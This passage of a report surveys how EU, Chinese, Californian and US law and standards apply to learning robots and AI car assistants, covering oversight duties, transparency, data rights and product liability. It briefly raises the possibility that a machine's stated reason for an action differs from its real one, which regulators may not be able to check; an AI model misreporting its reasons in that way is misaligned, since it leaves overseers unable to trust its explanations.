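The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The maker must also ensure that data on its safety-related decisions are kept for a year. A robot that overwrites camera pictures after a day or two to protect privacy would still have to keep the decision data for that year.

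The Regulation comes closer than vehicle law to requiring explanations. Where relevant, these machines must respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures, and communicate what they are going to do and why. But the requirement does not specify how an authority should check that the stated reason is the real one.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. An independent body has to examine a learning system only if it performs a safety function and has "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether that term covers a network that the manufacturer trained before sale and then froze. A robot with a frozen network and a growing memory is even harder to classify.

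It is also uncertain whether the Machinery Regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances that already fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a maker could argue that a robot that folds laundry is such an appliance. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation would then cover some of what those laws leave out. It applies to consumer products in general and lists a product's ability to learn among the factors in judging its safety. A buyer can check the declaration of conformity to see which laws the maker claims to have followed.

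The Machinery Regulation treats a change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the maker had not foreseen or planned it and it creates a risk that needs new protective measures. A maker's own scheduled personality update would therefore normally not count. The maker still has to consider such updates in its original risk assessment, so an assessor should ask to see that part of the assessment.

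Standards give the detail that laws leave out, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation, so it may apply to a humanoid in a factory but not to one in a home. ISO 13482 is more relevant to home robots, since its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. ISO has been revising it, so a maker that claims compliance should name the edition. Neither standard includes a test of whether a robot understands what it hears. The planned ISO 25785-1 covers robots that must balance to stay upright, but excludes their use in homes.

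In China, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robot standards in early 2026, with sections on complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework organises China's existing and planned standards but is not a safety test. A maker such as XPeng could follow every standard in it without showing that its robot would refuse to pour bleach into a drinking glass.

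### Rules written for chat systems

Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty applies whatever the device, so it covers assistants in cars and robots. However, this provision does not require anyone to tell a home robot's owner when a remote employee starts speaking through the robot.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's stricter duties, which apply to high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The list includes recognising emotions from people's faces or voices, so a companion robot that does this may become high-risk at the earlier date. The maker of a home robot should be able to say whether its safety software has to meet the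 Act's duties directly or through other product law.

Cars are largely exempt from the direct high-risk duties because the EU plans to include equivalent requirements in vehicle law. This works while the assistant and the controller are separate, since the transparency duty then covers the assistant and vehicle law covers the controller. If a single network did both jobs, the whole network could be a safety component. Read literally, the exemption might then remove the transparency duty from the part that talks, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

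China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a human personality and engages people emotionally. The draft of December 2025 applied to products as well as services and did not exclude machines with bodies. It required reminders that the user was talking to an AI, including after two hours of continuous use, and an easy way to leave the conversation. The rules would probably cover a companion robot but not a car assistant that only sets destinations, though a maker should confirm this against the final text.

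California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that do neither, which suggests that physical devices are not automatically exempt. A home robot with persistent memory and a friendly character could easily qualify, and so could some of Grok's characters in a car.

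Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. These protections for minors are weaker in a family car, because the account usually belongs to a parent and the operator may not know that a child is using it. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

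### Rights over memories and logs

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the EU rights to see, correct and delete personal data about them, with some exceptions. These rights apply to a robot's memory entries and voiceprints. Voiceprints have extra protection when a machine uses them to identify people. An owner who records her household for private purposes is usually exempt from the regulation, but a company that collects the same recordings is not. A visitor can therefore ask the robot's maker what data it holds about him.

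These rights may also apply to trained models. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case whether it is. The law may therefore treat some trained parameters as personal data, even though it is difficult to delete one person's data from them.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data their use generates. It explicitly covers virtual assistants that interact with such products. This gives an owner a legal basis for requesting much of a robot's log after an accident, but not necessarily the maker's analysis of that log.

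### Who pays when someone is hurt

Vehicle rules make the driver responsible for driving, but they do not determine who pays compensation. If a supervised car hits a cyclist after a spoken command, the cyclist can usually claim from the driver's or owner's insurer under national law. The cyclist or the insurer may then claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective.

In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive counts software as a product and makes a company liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A maker cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use.

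When a machine acts on a spoken request, liability depends on whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect. A car that turns into a cyclist because someone said "turn right here" would probably fail this test, since a safe car checks the cycle lane before turning, whatever the instruction. The maker would have a better defence if the driver had pressed the accelerator to override the car. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example if a passenger was hurt after distracting the driver.

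Remembered preferences change how a machine behaves after it leaves the factory, and the Directive tells courts to consider a product's ability to learn after sale. If the son's remembered request caused the invented bath accident, his contribution would not reduce what the maker owes for a defect. The maker might still recover money from him under national law, but a court would surely ask why a passing remark could override a safe bath temperature.

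When the language model in a car or robot comes from another company, an injured person may have a claim against both companies. The maker of the complete machine is liable for the whole product, and the supplier of a defective component is liable too. If Grok caused an accident in a Tesla, the victim could in principle claim the full amount from either Tesla or SpaceX, and the two companies would then divide the cost. SpaceX would have a defence if the fault lay in how Tesla designed the car around the model.

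The outcome of a case will often depend on what each side can prove. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective until the maker proves otherwise. A maker that kept no log of retrieved memories has none to disclose, but without that log it will also struggle to rebut a presumption against it.

The new rules cover older machines less clearly. A car sold in 2025 falls under the previous directive, which did not clearly include software. If the car receives a new language model in 2027, an injured person could argue that the model is itself a product that the company put on the market after the new rules began. Courts have not yet decided this.

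In the United States, an injured person can sue under state product liability law for a defective design or inadequate warnings. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a driver's admitted inattention does not necessarily protect the maker. ETSC reports that Tesla has also settled a case brought by the daughter of a woman who died after a Tesla in FSD mode hit her in 2023.

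American law is less clear about harm from conversation alone. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design to proceed, but the companies later settled, so no jury decided them. A person injured by a robot's arm has a more familiar claim, because courts have long treated machines as products. The case will be harder if the robot moved as designed and only its advice was wrong.
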